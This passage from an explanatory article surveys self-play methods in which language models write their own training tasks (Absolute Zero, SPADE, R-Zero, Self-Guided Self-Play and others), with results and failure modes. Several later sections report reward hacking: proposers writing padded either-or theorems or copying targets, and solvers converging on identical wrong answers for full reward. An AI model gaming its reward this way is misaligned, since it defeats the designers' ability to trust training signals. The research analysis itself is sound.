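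Two features that people designed mattered more. Showing the proposer earlier exercises added 3.0 points, probably because it led to more varied programs, and having all three kinds of exercise instead of one added 3.5. The proposer also gets a good deal of direction from its instructions, which call for a kind of "I.Q. test" that needs long, multi-step reasoning and include suggested data structures and programming techniques.

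Several attempts to improve the proposer made no clear difference. One rewarded more complex programs and another rewarded more varied ones. A third made the proposer build new programs out of old ones, which was meant to make the exercises progressively harder, but the model often just called an old program and returned its result, which added no difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also tried starting from LeetCode, a collection of programming problems written by people, instead of the model's own initial exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower.

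These experiments provide very little evidence about a system that has outgrown problems written by humans. The starting models had learned from a vast amount of human text, including mathematics and code, so the exercises may have given them new skills or mainly brought out skills they already had. The benchmarks measure only what people chose to test. None of the models was close to superhuman. After training, the 7-billion-parameter coder solved 6 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so it could still learn a lot from human mathematics.

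### Starting from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models without any human text. Both start from random weights, with no prior training. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations of them. Each program prints a series of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other, the learner, tries to predict each byte from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The language has no syntax errors, so even a nonsensical program will run.

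Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but it could have earned that reward by adding random bytes. They chose a measure of learning progress:

reward = |g · P(θ_half − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient, which shows how training on this output would change the learner's weights. θ_now is the learner's current weights, θ_half is its weights halfway through the training so far, and P scales each weight by the size of its usual training step. The reward is large if the output would move the learner strongly along the path it has been following. Output that the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero, and random output pushes the weights in unrelated directions, so both get a small reward. The reward can be computed without testing the learner before and after training on each program. But a program that taught the learner something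 entirely unrelated to its past learning would also get a small reward.

The researchers tested the learner on natural data that it had never trained on: web text, source code, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and formal mathematics. They measured how many bits it needed per byte. A model that has learned nothing needs 8. As a control, they trained learners on programs drawn at random from the same language. They also ran the full method with the rewards shuffled, so that each program received another program's score. These are the results for models with a million parameters, averaging the predictions of four of them:

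| Data | Random programs | Rewards shuffled | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Speech | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Practice on self-made programs clearly helped the learner predict real data. The last row is a useful check, because nothing can predict random bytes. The effect is modest in absolute terms. At 5.34 bits per byte, the learner could compress web text by about a third, and an ordinary zip program usually does better.

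As with Absolute Zero, rewarding the right tasks helped, but much of the improvement did not depend on it. Cowsik and colleagues point out that shuffling the rewards made the results much worse, so it matters which programs earn them. Yet on web text, the method with shuffled rewards kept about three quarters of its advantage over random programs, presumably because of other parts of the method, such as replaying earlier programs. On photographs, it kept only about a third.

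A more obvious measure of progress is the actual fall in the learner's error after one update. Using it as the reward gave a result of 7.40 on web text, barely better than random programs, and results varied widely between runs. Bhaskara and Wang had a similar problem with one-step improvement in their grid of pictures.

The generator improved with training. Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on programs from different stages of its training, and the learners trained on later programs were better at predicting text, audio and images. The later programs also contained more learnable information by Finzi and colleagues' measure. Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers, powers and other well-known sequences. A sample of 164 million random programs produced none of these sequences except simple arithmetic ones.

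The learner also picked up a more general skill. It could often apply a rule to a new case after seeing a few examples, without further training. In one test, each example was two numbers and their sum (starting again from 0 after 255). After about four examples the learner began to get part of the sum right, and after eight it began to add correctly. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability.

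In larger tests, with models of up to about 25 million parameters, Cowsik and colleagues added artificial languages as a second control. A program drew the languages' grammars at random from a scheme designed by people. Practice on these languages prepared models better for text and code, while self-play prepared them better for images, music and speech. A human who knows what a model will be used for can still choose more suitable practice. The error of the self-play models fell steadily as computing increased. On web text, the part of the error that more self-play could remove shrank by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in computing.

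The rest of the error would remain, because it depends on facts about the world. A learner can discover from programs that patterns repeat and structures nest, but not how English words are spelled or what the capital of France is. Cowsik and colleagues therefore see the method as a possible preparation for learning from natural data, not a replacement for it. In a test, a model that started with self-play needed 28% less image data and 35% less audio data to finish learning than one that started from random weights. These figures leave out the computing used for self-play, and the difference in error between the models had narrowed considerably by the end.

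The experiment also used some human data. The researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but never to train the models, and they selected the reward after trying several others.

### Building whole environments

In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead give the proposer more human material and ask it for much larger tasks. The proposer writes an entire environment, a program that sets up a situation, responds to each of the solver's actions and assigns the score. Some environments are games or puzzles that take many turns. Others simulate an office system in which the solver has to use software tools to look up and change records.

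The proposer also writes a hint for each environment. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference in its average score serves as an estimate of regret:

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

Dennis and colleagues needed a second agent to show that a better score was possible. Here the same model, given a hint, replaces that agent. In one environment, for example, the solver had to find the right settings for an audio signal. It averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a regret of 0.35. The instructions forbid hints that give the answer, because such hints would make a pure guessing game look instructive. Regret makes up only 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the solver succeeds, and is highest when it succeeds 40% to 60% of the time.

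Liu and colleagues trained three models from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 family on games. They compared SPADE with training on a fixed set of environments that the same model had written in advance, and with RLVE, which has 400 human-designed environments whose difficulty adapts to the learner. All the methods started from the same models and ran for the same number of iterations, so the comparison is fairer than the one for Absolute Zero. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

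| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed environments written by the model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE, designed by people | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

On average across eight tests, SPADE did better than the human-designed environments at every model size, by 5.3 points for the largest model. But four of the tests are sets of puzzles that resemble the training games, and they account for about 82% of the largest model's gain. Its scores on two years of AIME rose by only 1.3 and 0.9 points. Part of SPADE's lead over RLVE also comes from RLVE making the largest model worse at AIME. On the two smaller models, RLVE produced better AIME scores than SPADE.

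In separate runs, the models practised on simulated software tools. The largest model improved from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use. On two other tests, it improved from 49.0 to 54.7 and from 49.0 to 52.6. The gain was largest on the test that most resembled the training environments. The researchers had written the proposer's instructions with this family of tests in mind, although the proposer never had access to the test questions.

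Training the proposer may matter more for whole environments than for short programs. With neither that training nor a memory of past environments, the largest model's average fell to 40.5, below the 50.2 it had scored before any training. The environments were as varied as in the full system, so repetition was not the cause. The test does not isolate the effect of the training, because removing the memory alone lowered the score from 58.3 to 53.2. Over the run, the share of physics environments that revealed the necessary formula at the start fell from 25% to 5% although the instructions stayed the same, which suggests that the training changed what the proposer wrote.

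Using a stronger outside model to write the tasks did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write a fixed set of environments in advance, and training on these gave an average of 53.0. The set could not change as the solver improved, and this setup also lacked the memory, so the comparison again mixes several causes.

### What people still supply

SPADE's proposer receives passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, including web pages, textbooks and, for the tool environments, computer code. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, the average fell to 53.5 and the environments became nearly identical. At one point the proposer wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. People also chose the six skills the games should exercise, such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning. With only two of these skills, the average was 53.7, so the longer list accounted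 for more than half of the total gain.

All three systems write their own tasks, but they depend on people in different ways:

| | Absolute Zero Reasoner | Self-play pretraining | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained on human text and code | Random | Trained on human text and code |
| Documents for the proposer | None | None | 15,000 |
| Range of tasks | Three kinds of Python exercise | Any program in a small language | Games for six skills, or simulated tools |
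| Written instructions for the proposer | Detailed | None | Detailed |
| What determines the correct answer | Running the program | Running the program | Scoring code written by the proposer |
| Proposer's reward | A formula chosen by people | A formula chosen by people | A formula chosen by people |

SPADE's scoring code is a potential weakness. In the other two systems, the answer is whatever the program outputs, so they don't need a separate answer key that could be wrong. In SPADE, the model writes the rule for success, so an environment can run without errors and still reward the wrong action. The system checks that the code works and, for the tool environments, that a solver can meet every goal. It has no general way to check that a goal is worth learning to meet.

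Yang and colleagues describe a five-level ladder based on what people must keep supplying while a model learns. At the first level, people judge each answer. At the second, reusable checkers do the judging. At the third, rewards need no human judgement, and at the fourth, the model also generates its own tasks. The fifth is an ideal system in which the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. The three systems here belong near the fourth level, since they generate their own tasks but people fixed the formula that rewards the proposer. The ladder leaves out how much human knowledge went into a system beforehand, so it puts Absolute Zero close to self-play pretraining, although Absolute Zero began with a model that could already program and self-play pretraining began with random numbers.

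The models that began with human text became better at mathematics, science and using software. The one that began with nothing learned patterns common to many kinds of data, but would need natural data to learn a language or facts about the world. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposer cannot write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. A stronger model could write harder environments, but their experiments do not show whether a model could become that strong by training only on environments it wrote itself.

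## Experiments that remove the outside check

In Absolute Zero, the Python interpreter screens out programs that crash or change their output from run to run, and it supplies the correct answers. A system without a verifier would have to decide for itself which tasks are sound and which answers are right. Researchers have tested this by removing one or both of these functions, using small language models whose mistakes people can still detect.

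### Separating sound tasks from correct answers

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs and predict their outputs. Their task filter checks each program for the same two faults before it enters the training pool. With the filter off, anything in the right format enters the pool.

The experiments also varied the rewards. The solver made 16 attempts at each program. In some runs, an attempt earned 1 if it matched the interpreter's output. In others, it earned the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often. The system counted failures by comparing the solver's answers with either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

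Pu and colleagues ran the same seven combinations in Python and in a small artificial language. Each score is the share of test questions the solver answered correctly.

| Task filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | True outputs | True outputs | 0.71 | 0.61 |
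| On | True outputs | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed outputs | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True outputs | True outputs | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed outputs | True outputs | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True outputs | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed outputs | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one that learned from true outputs, as long as the filter was in place. Without the filter, every run collapsed and ended far below the untrained model, even when the solver learned from true outputs. Tests of finding inputs and writing code showed the same pattern.

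The filtered runs still had an outside check, because the interpreter ran every program. They show that a model can improve without an answer key if something else guarantees that each question has one definite answer.

### Two routes to collapse

Runs that rewarded agreement collapsed because a wrong answer receives the same reward as a right one if it is equally common. Suppose five of the 16 attempts give the correct output, six share a wrong one and the other five all differ. Each correct attempt receives a reward of 5/16, or 0.31, while each attempt with the most common wrong answer receives 6/16, or 0.38. Training reinforces that wrong answer most, so it becomes more common and its reward rises further. Once all 16 attempts agree, the training signal disappears, so further training can't correct the error. Within about 200 steps, the solver's attempts in the unfiltered runs almost always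 agreed on an answer, and that answer was almost always wrong.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for giving its most common answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. This also explains why such training often helps at first. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, rewarding the most common answer will make it more accurate.

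Runs that used true outputs failed for another reason. Without the filter, the pool filled with programs whose output could change from run to run. For example, a program might put three words into a set and then turn the set into a list. Python can return the words in any of six orders, so a solver that understands the program may still match the recorded output only about one time in six. The recorded output is correct, but matching it depends mostly on luck, so the solver learns little from the result. The proposer's reward may have made this worse, since it is high for tasks that the solver fails, including those that nobody could answer reliably.

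The filter blocks this second route directly. Its effect on the first is less obvious, because it plays no part in scoring the solver's answers. The likely explanation is that when a program has one definite output, careful attempts reach the same answer while mistaken ones tend to differ from one another, so agreement is a reasonable guide to correctness.

Surprisingly, when the filter was off and the solver earned reward for agreement, the model collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to such a proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver settles on a shared answer more quickly. Since nothing checks that answer, cleaner programs only speed up false consensus.

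That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which seems to count against it. And in the artificial language, the run whose proposer had access to true outputs ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18.

### A filter that leaks

No real filter is perfect, so Pu and colleagues gave each program that failed the test a fixed chance of getting in anyway. They rewarded the solver only for agreement. A 5% leak rate means that 5% of the rejected programs got in, so the share of bad tasks in the pool can differ from 5%.

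At a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its score on held-out output prediction fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668. That score was 0.651 at a 20% leak and 0.004 at a 40% leak.

A broader score, which averaged in other kinds of question, fell below the untrained model's 0.313 later, at a 70% leak. But nearly all the benefit of training had gone by a 40% leak, when the score was 0.329, compared with 0.619 with no leak.

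The gap in training was the earliest warning sign, but measuring it requires true answers. A system that really had no outside check could measure its rising agreement but not whether its accuracy was rising too.

Loosening the filter, with leaks of up to 20%, did not increase the supply of new programs, and the strict filter gave the best scores. A larger supply could have helped, because late in the run with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs qualified for the pool and the solver was using mostly old ones.

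Pu and colleagues also tried 150 steps with the strict filter, followed by a 5% leak. The model scored about as well as it did without the leak until step 400, but at step 500 it scored 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. This is odd because a 5% leak from the beginning had barely lowered the same score. Results may vary considerably between runs, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the overall pattern.

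### A language without ambiguous tasks

The artificial language has two variables and 15 operations on whole numbers. An expression such as ADD(x, MUL(2, y)) always gives 11 when x is 3 and y is 4. There are no sets, decimals, random numbers or side effects. An expression can fail, for instance by dividing by zero, but it can never give two different outputs for the same inputs.

The language rules out the ambiguous tasks that ruined the Python runs, which explains why the unfiltered runs with true outputs stayed near the untrained level of 0.53 instead of collapsing. It does not prevent agreement on wrong answers, and the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement still got worse.

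The gains in this language are less certain than the losses. Each test had 150 questions, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about four percentage points. A rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could be partly luck, but a fall to 0.18 is too large for luck to explain.

The rules of Go give the same protection. Designers can therefore avoid some bad tasks by choosing the environment well, but this narrows the range of possible tasks. For example, a language with only whole numbers cannot express most of the programs that people want written.

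### R-Zero and the majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an interpreter altogether. Their proposer and solver begin as two copies of one language model and then train separately. The proposer writes a mathematics problem, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The proposer's reward is

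1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch. Here p is the share of answers that match the label, so the reward is highest when half of them do. The system then keeps only problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match, and trains the solver to give the label.

This worked well for a short time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on average over seven mathematics tests. Absolute Zero's programming exercises raised the same model to 46.4. Then the gains reversed. In one series of runs, Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to judge how many labels were correct:

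| Round | Average mathematics score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

In another sample, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over three rounds. The levels differ between the two judges and samples, but the direction is the same. The problems also got harder. The solver saved after the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly, but only 47% of those from the third. A majority vote is least reliable on problems just beyond the solver's ability, which are also the ones the proposer is rewarded most for writing.

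Bad labels can't fully explain the decline, as Huang and colleagues point out. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when more than half its labels were wrong, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct. Larger models took longer to decline in these tests, but all of them eventually did. Using one model for both roles made the results worse. Its score peaked after the first round, and by the third round only one in three of its labels was correct.

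### Problems with no answer

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that many of R-Zero's problems had no proper answer because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, to judge samples of 200 problems from each round. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

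Li and colleagues found that only 27.6% of the problems that passed R-Zero's filter in the fifth round were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove badly posed problems because these would produce very little agreement.

For example, suppose a problem gives the perimeter of a rectangle as 20 and asks for its area. Half the attempts might assume a square and answer 25, while the others assume different shapes. The problem then appears to have the ideal difficulty, so it earns the proposer the highest reward and passes the filter, even though the perimeter alone doesn't determine the area. Many sound, easy problems fail the same filter because nearly all attempts agree.

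Li and colleagues tested whether invalid problems do harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. Both versions included the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second. The model's average score rose from 46.2 to 49.9 with the repaired set but only to 46.5 with the original, so the invalid problems cancelled almost the entire gain.

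The problems also became repetitive. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up about 60% of a sample, because the repetition penalty compared only wording and did not catch the same exercise when it was reworded.

Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid problems, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The solver's judgements then help set the proposer's reward and filter the problems, while a frozen copy of the original model checks for repeated problem types. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6. R-Quest collapsed late in training without the validity judgements, but declined only mildly without the repetition check.

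R-Quest still labels its problems by majority vote, so this is further evidence that sound tasks matter a great deal. But the standard of soundness came from a stronger model, and the most capable system would have no stronger model to draw on. A tenth of the solver's training in each round also repeated material from that initial lesson.

### Sound problems without answers

If unsound tasks were the only danger, agreement should be a safe reward on problems that people have already checked. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They used existing sets of human-written problems but hid the answers. The model attempted each problem 32 times and received a reward of 1 for each attempt that gave the most common answer.

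At first the model improved about as fast as one that learned from the true answers. Its score on three competition tests roughly doubled. On two of the training sets, one made up of past AIME problems, its peak score matched that of the model trained with answers. On the harder DAPO set, its score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with answers kept improving. Its score also collapsed on the easier MATH set after more than two passes through the problems.

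After the collapse, the model wrote an essentially random string of words and ended with the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, because the model is rewarded when its answers agree with each other. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an especially clear case in another small model. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts ended in 0, so they all earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines when three other small models trained on their own majority votes.

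Sound tasks are therefore not always enough. This seems to conflict with the filtered runs in *Survive or Collapse*, which stayed stable and where a reward for agreement did no visible harm. The tasks differed, and working out a short program may leave less room for a shared mistake than solving a competition problem does. The runs may also have been too short for harm to appear. The solver received eight programs per step for at most 700 steps, or 5,600 programs in all. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, and their model had seen at least 6,400 before its score on the DAPO set began to fall. The filter prevented the early collapse, but nobody knows whether it would prevent a late one.

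Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- They used the original model's majority votes as permanent labels. Training became much more stable and worked about as well. Many of these labels were presumably wrong, but the model could no longer change them by changing its answers.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. The model kept improving through three passes and came close to the result of training on the full set with true answers. Choosing problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself worked without any answer key.
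- They stopped training at the peak. A labelled test set containing 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170, was enough to find it.

Stopping early requires a few human answers again, but only for testing. It also limits how much the model can learn. The fixed labels have a similar weakness, since they reflect the model's judgement before it improved.

The number of training problems also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, again without answers, its accuracy rose slightly and then stayed level. They suspect that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, so its attempts all agreed and the training signal stopped. With thousands of fresh problems, the model can keep gaining reward from a shortcut that works on all of them.

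It is unclear how far these findings extend. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can sometimes substitute for a real check, but says it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

### Tasks with no right answer

A majority vote needs short answers that can match exactly, but two good letters of condolence will never match word for word. For tasks like this, *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead researcher as R-Zero, replaced the vote with a hint.

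The proposer writes a request and a short hint for answering it better. The solver first answers without the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely that same answer becomes once the solver has the hint:

δ = average over the words of the first answer of [log P(word without the hint) − log P(word with the hint)]

If the hint halves the probability of every word, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. If the hint adds nothing the solver hadn't already considered, δ is near zero. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The solver then answers again with the hint, and training makes it more likely to produce that kind of answer without one. SPADE also compares attempts with and without a hint, but it has a score for each attempt, while G-Zero has only the solver's own probabilities.

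The weakness is that δ measures change rather than improvement. A hint to answer in Welsh would make an English letter very unlikely without making the answer any better. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible performance if the requests are varied enough and the hinted answers are better most of the time. A verifier would normally establish the second condition.

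In practice, the system relies on filters that its designers wrote. It discards the half of the answer pairs with the largest δ, partly because large shifts often seem to come from hints that give the answer away. This conflicts with the proposer's reward, which is highest for the shifts that the filter removes. The system also drops pairs in which the hinted answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the first answer, is highly repetitive, or begins by copying the request.

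After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for a Llama model of the same size. Four of the seven scores come from one instruction-following test, marked in different ways, so that test dominates the average. On open-ended conversation, the Llama model's score rose from 24.1 to 27.9, while the Qwen model's fell from 8.9 to 8.5. A larger language model judged those conversations, so the evidence of improvement there also depends on a proxy.

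Gains this small, over two rounds, are weak evidence of whether the method would keep working, but they fit a wider pattern. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that systems learn from, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's self-assessment at the bottom. In general, researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked signals.

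Most of these filters also depend on people knowing in advance how a task can go wrong. Running a program twice is a good test because programmers know that unstable output is a common fault. However, it cannot separate a useful exercise from a valid but pointless one. We have no comparable test of whether a request for career advice is sound.

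## Long training runs and proposers that exploit their reward

A proof checker prevents the collapse through wrong answers, but it does not measure whether a theorem was worth proving. A proposer could therefore fill a training run with exercises that have correct answers but teach the solver nothing useful. A short experiment might end before this happened. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran such training for much longer than earlier studies and found that it does happen.

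### Stepping stones to unsolved theorems

The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible in the proof language Lean. The targets came from a large collection of mathematics problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, which software had translated into Lean. The researchers removed problems that existing programs solved easily, statements whose negation a program could prove, and statements that a language model judged unprovable.

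Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model that already had extensive training in Lean. One is the solver, one is the proposer, and the third, called the Guide, scores the proposer's theorems. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver makes eight attempts at every target.
2. For each target it has never solved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier and should help with the target.
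3. The solver makes eight attempts at each new theorem, and Lean checks all the proofs.
4. The Guide scores the new theorems, and training then updates the solver and the proposer. The Guide stays fixed.

Schaul imagined a similar system for the Riemann hypothesis but set aside the question of how much time self-written lemmas would save. Bailey and colleagues measured the time saved on far easier theorems.

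### A reward with two factors

The proposer's reward for a new theorem is

reward = (1 − s) × Guide score

where s is the solver's success rate. The first factor is a learnability reward much like the one in *Absolute Zero*. It drops to zero if every attempt fails, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The second factor is

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

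Relevance is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains an assumption it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole Guide score is 0.

Suppose the proposer writes three theorems for the same unsolved target:

| New theorem | Correct proofs out of 8 | 1 − s | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score | Reward |
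|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, useful lemma | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| A loosely related statement with a spare assumption | 1 | 0.875 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.63 |
| A tangle of unrelated alternatives | 1 | 0.875 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clear lemma would rank last on difficulty alone. Multiplying the two scores puts it first, because a theorem must score reasonably well on both to earn much. If the system added the scores instead, the tangled theorem would still earn something for being hard. Before training, the system rescales each batch's rewards to a range of 0 to 1.

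### Results and the estimated ceiling

Bailey and colleagues compared their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, with the best of three ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tried, trained on the targets alone. That method solved 1,977 targets at least once in four million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that method's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher.

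Such a ceiling can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated it by fitting the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues had used. They plotted the share of targets solved so far against the number of attempts, their measure of computing effort. They left out the first 100,000 attempts because the rapid early gains distorted the fit. Refitting the curve to 100 random halves of the data gave ceilings with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and dropping the last 30% of the run lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. A 7% gap is much larger than either figure. But these checks only test how well the curve fits one run, and a second run might differ by more. The formula also assumes that progress levels off, so the fit can estimate a ceiling but cannot show that one exists.

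After 200 rounds, or 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts at each. The smaller model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. The comparison shows how far practice on particular problems can make up for size, but it is little evidence of which model would do better on new ones.

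Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. It made eight million attempts, twice as many as ordinary reinforcement learning, and a second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few of these targets by luck. Still, Self-Guided Self-Play made steady progress on them from the start. For the last 300 targets it solved, more of the new theorems written for each target were at a suitable level for training as the solver came closer to proving that target. We would expect this pattern if the new theorems helped the solver reach the targets, but a solver that was improving for other reasons might also produce it.

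### What each part contributed

The researchers then changed or removed parts of the system.

| Version | Targets solved in the long run |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.1% (estimated ceiling) |
| No Guide | 65.5% (estimated ceiling) |
| Frozen proposer, no Guide | Fewer than without the Guide, more than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No targets shown to the proposer, no Guide | No more than ordinary reinforcement learning |
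| Full system with a solver that lost variety | No more than the same solver without a proposer |

Without the Guide, the proposer learned to exploit its reward. After about four million attempts, it began to produce many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but these did not help with the targets. Over 80% of them had an either-or conclusion, such as "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions grew to almost ten times the usual length.

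Either-or statements probably earned a high reward because they are hard to prove without being deep. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so a proposer can hide one provable claim among several long, irrelevant ones. The solver will often fail to find it but will sometimes succeed, and this low but nonzero success rate earns a high learnability reward. The solver learns to search through irrelevant claims for a provable one.

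The full system produced few such theorems, but that shows only that the proposer followed the Guide's scoring rules, which explicitly penalise them. The number of targets solved is a better measure of whether the Guide helps, and by that measure the benefit was modest. The full system stayed ahead throughout, but the estimated ceilings differ by only 1.6 points. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.6, so the gap is no larger than the typical error. Longer runs might widen the gap, since the proposer's theorems degenerated only partway through.

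Showing the proposer unsolved targets mattered more than the Guide. With the targets but no Guide, the system still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the targets too, the entire advantage disappeared. The proposer still wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver, but they did not help it prove more targets.

A frozen proposer cannot learn to exploit its reward, because it no longer learns at all. DeepMind's AlphaProof used one when it practised on variations of a hard problem. But in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that a frozen proposer wrote, and fewer and fewer were hard enough to train on. Leaving the proposer untrained did little harm in *Absolute Zero*, but that run was much shorter and the proposer was not truly frozen.

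The solver can also cause the failure. Under CISPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same problem, the solver's attempts soon became nearly identical. Almost every theorem then had a success rate of 0 or 1, and the proposer gets no reward for either, so it could not learn. The best method trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half its attempts, and its attempts stayed varied.

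### Other rewards and other shortcuts

If difficulty is a poor guide to usefulness, a system could try to reward usefulness itself. *CompassPlay* (2026) does this by comparing two gradients, which show how training on a problem would change the solver's weights:

reward = cos(g, g_ref)

Here g is the gradient for the proposer's new problem, and g_ref is the gradient for reference problems that represent the skill the designers want. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients would push the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Two problems with the same success rate can therefore earn different rewards.

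The researchers tested this on the same 3,323 Lean targets. For each new theorem, they showed the proposer a target the solver had already solved and used the solver's proof of that target as the reference. The proposer learned to copy the target. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near copies, and an earlier check found that 77.5% were identical to the original apart from names and spacing.

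To stop the copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much of the wording the two theorems share. An exact copy then gets no reward, however well its gradient matches. The copy rate fell below 0.5%, and the system used 40% less computing to match the final result of a system trained with a success-rate reward. But its final lead was very small. After 150 rounds, it had solved 2,031 targets and the other system had solved 2,010, with one run of each.

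In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* used programming exercises like those in *Absolute Zero*. The reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The average score on mathematics tests was 50.4 with the CompassPlay reward and 47.7 with the Absolute Zero reward. With an untrained proposer, it was 48.0 in a single run, so the Absolute Zero reward seems not to have helped with mathematics, although it did raise coding scores.

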